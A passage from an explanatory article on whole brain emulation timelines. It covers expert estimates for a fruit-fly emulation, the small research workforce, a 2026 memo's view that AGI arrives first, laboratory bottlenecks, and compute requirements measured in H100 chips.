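They should get some fairly soon from small animals. In his interview with MIRI around 2014, Koene guessed that a first emulation of a fruit fly was at least 15 to 17 years away, and only if methods for mapping brain activity improved quickly. That points to about 2030 at the earliest, and Schons's range for a brain of that size is 2029 to 2034. So this date has not kept moving later, as dates for AI used to. If nobody has a convincing fly emulation by the late 2030s, his later dates will look much too early.

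### If advanced AI arrives first

All these dates depend on how many people do the research. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could change the pace. Advanced AI could also change it.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will arrive before human emulation. It estimates that emulation is decades away without AGI, but might follow within several years of AGI's arrival, though probably not within months. Even a very capable AI would have to wait while laboratories prepared and scanned a human brain, tested the method on mice, and measured how neurons behave.

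Schons also expects AI to help a great deal with some tasks, but doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process. Much of the work depends on tissue chemistry, and one slow step can hold up everything after it. If automation made neuron tracing a thousand times faster, a sample would still take just as long to absorb a dye.

The level of detail would still matter after AGI arrived. The memo estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, which large data centres already have. A model that included metabolites would need 10²⁵ FLOP/s by the roadmap's estimate, or about 150 billion H100s running at full speed. If emulation required that much detail, faster laboratory work alone could not make it possible within a few years. Researchers would also need far better computers, or a much smaller model that behaved the same way, like the compact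 copies of a single neuron that Spieler and colleagues trained.
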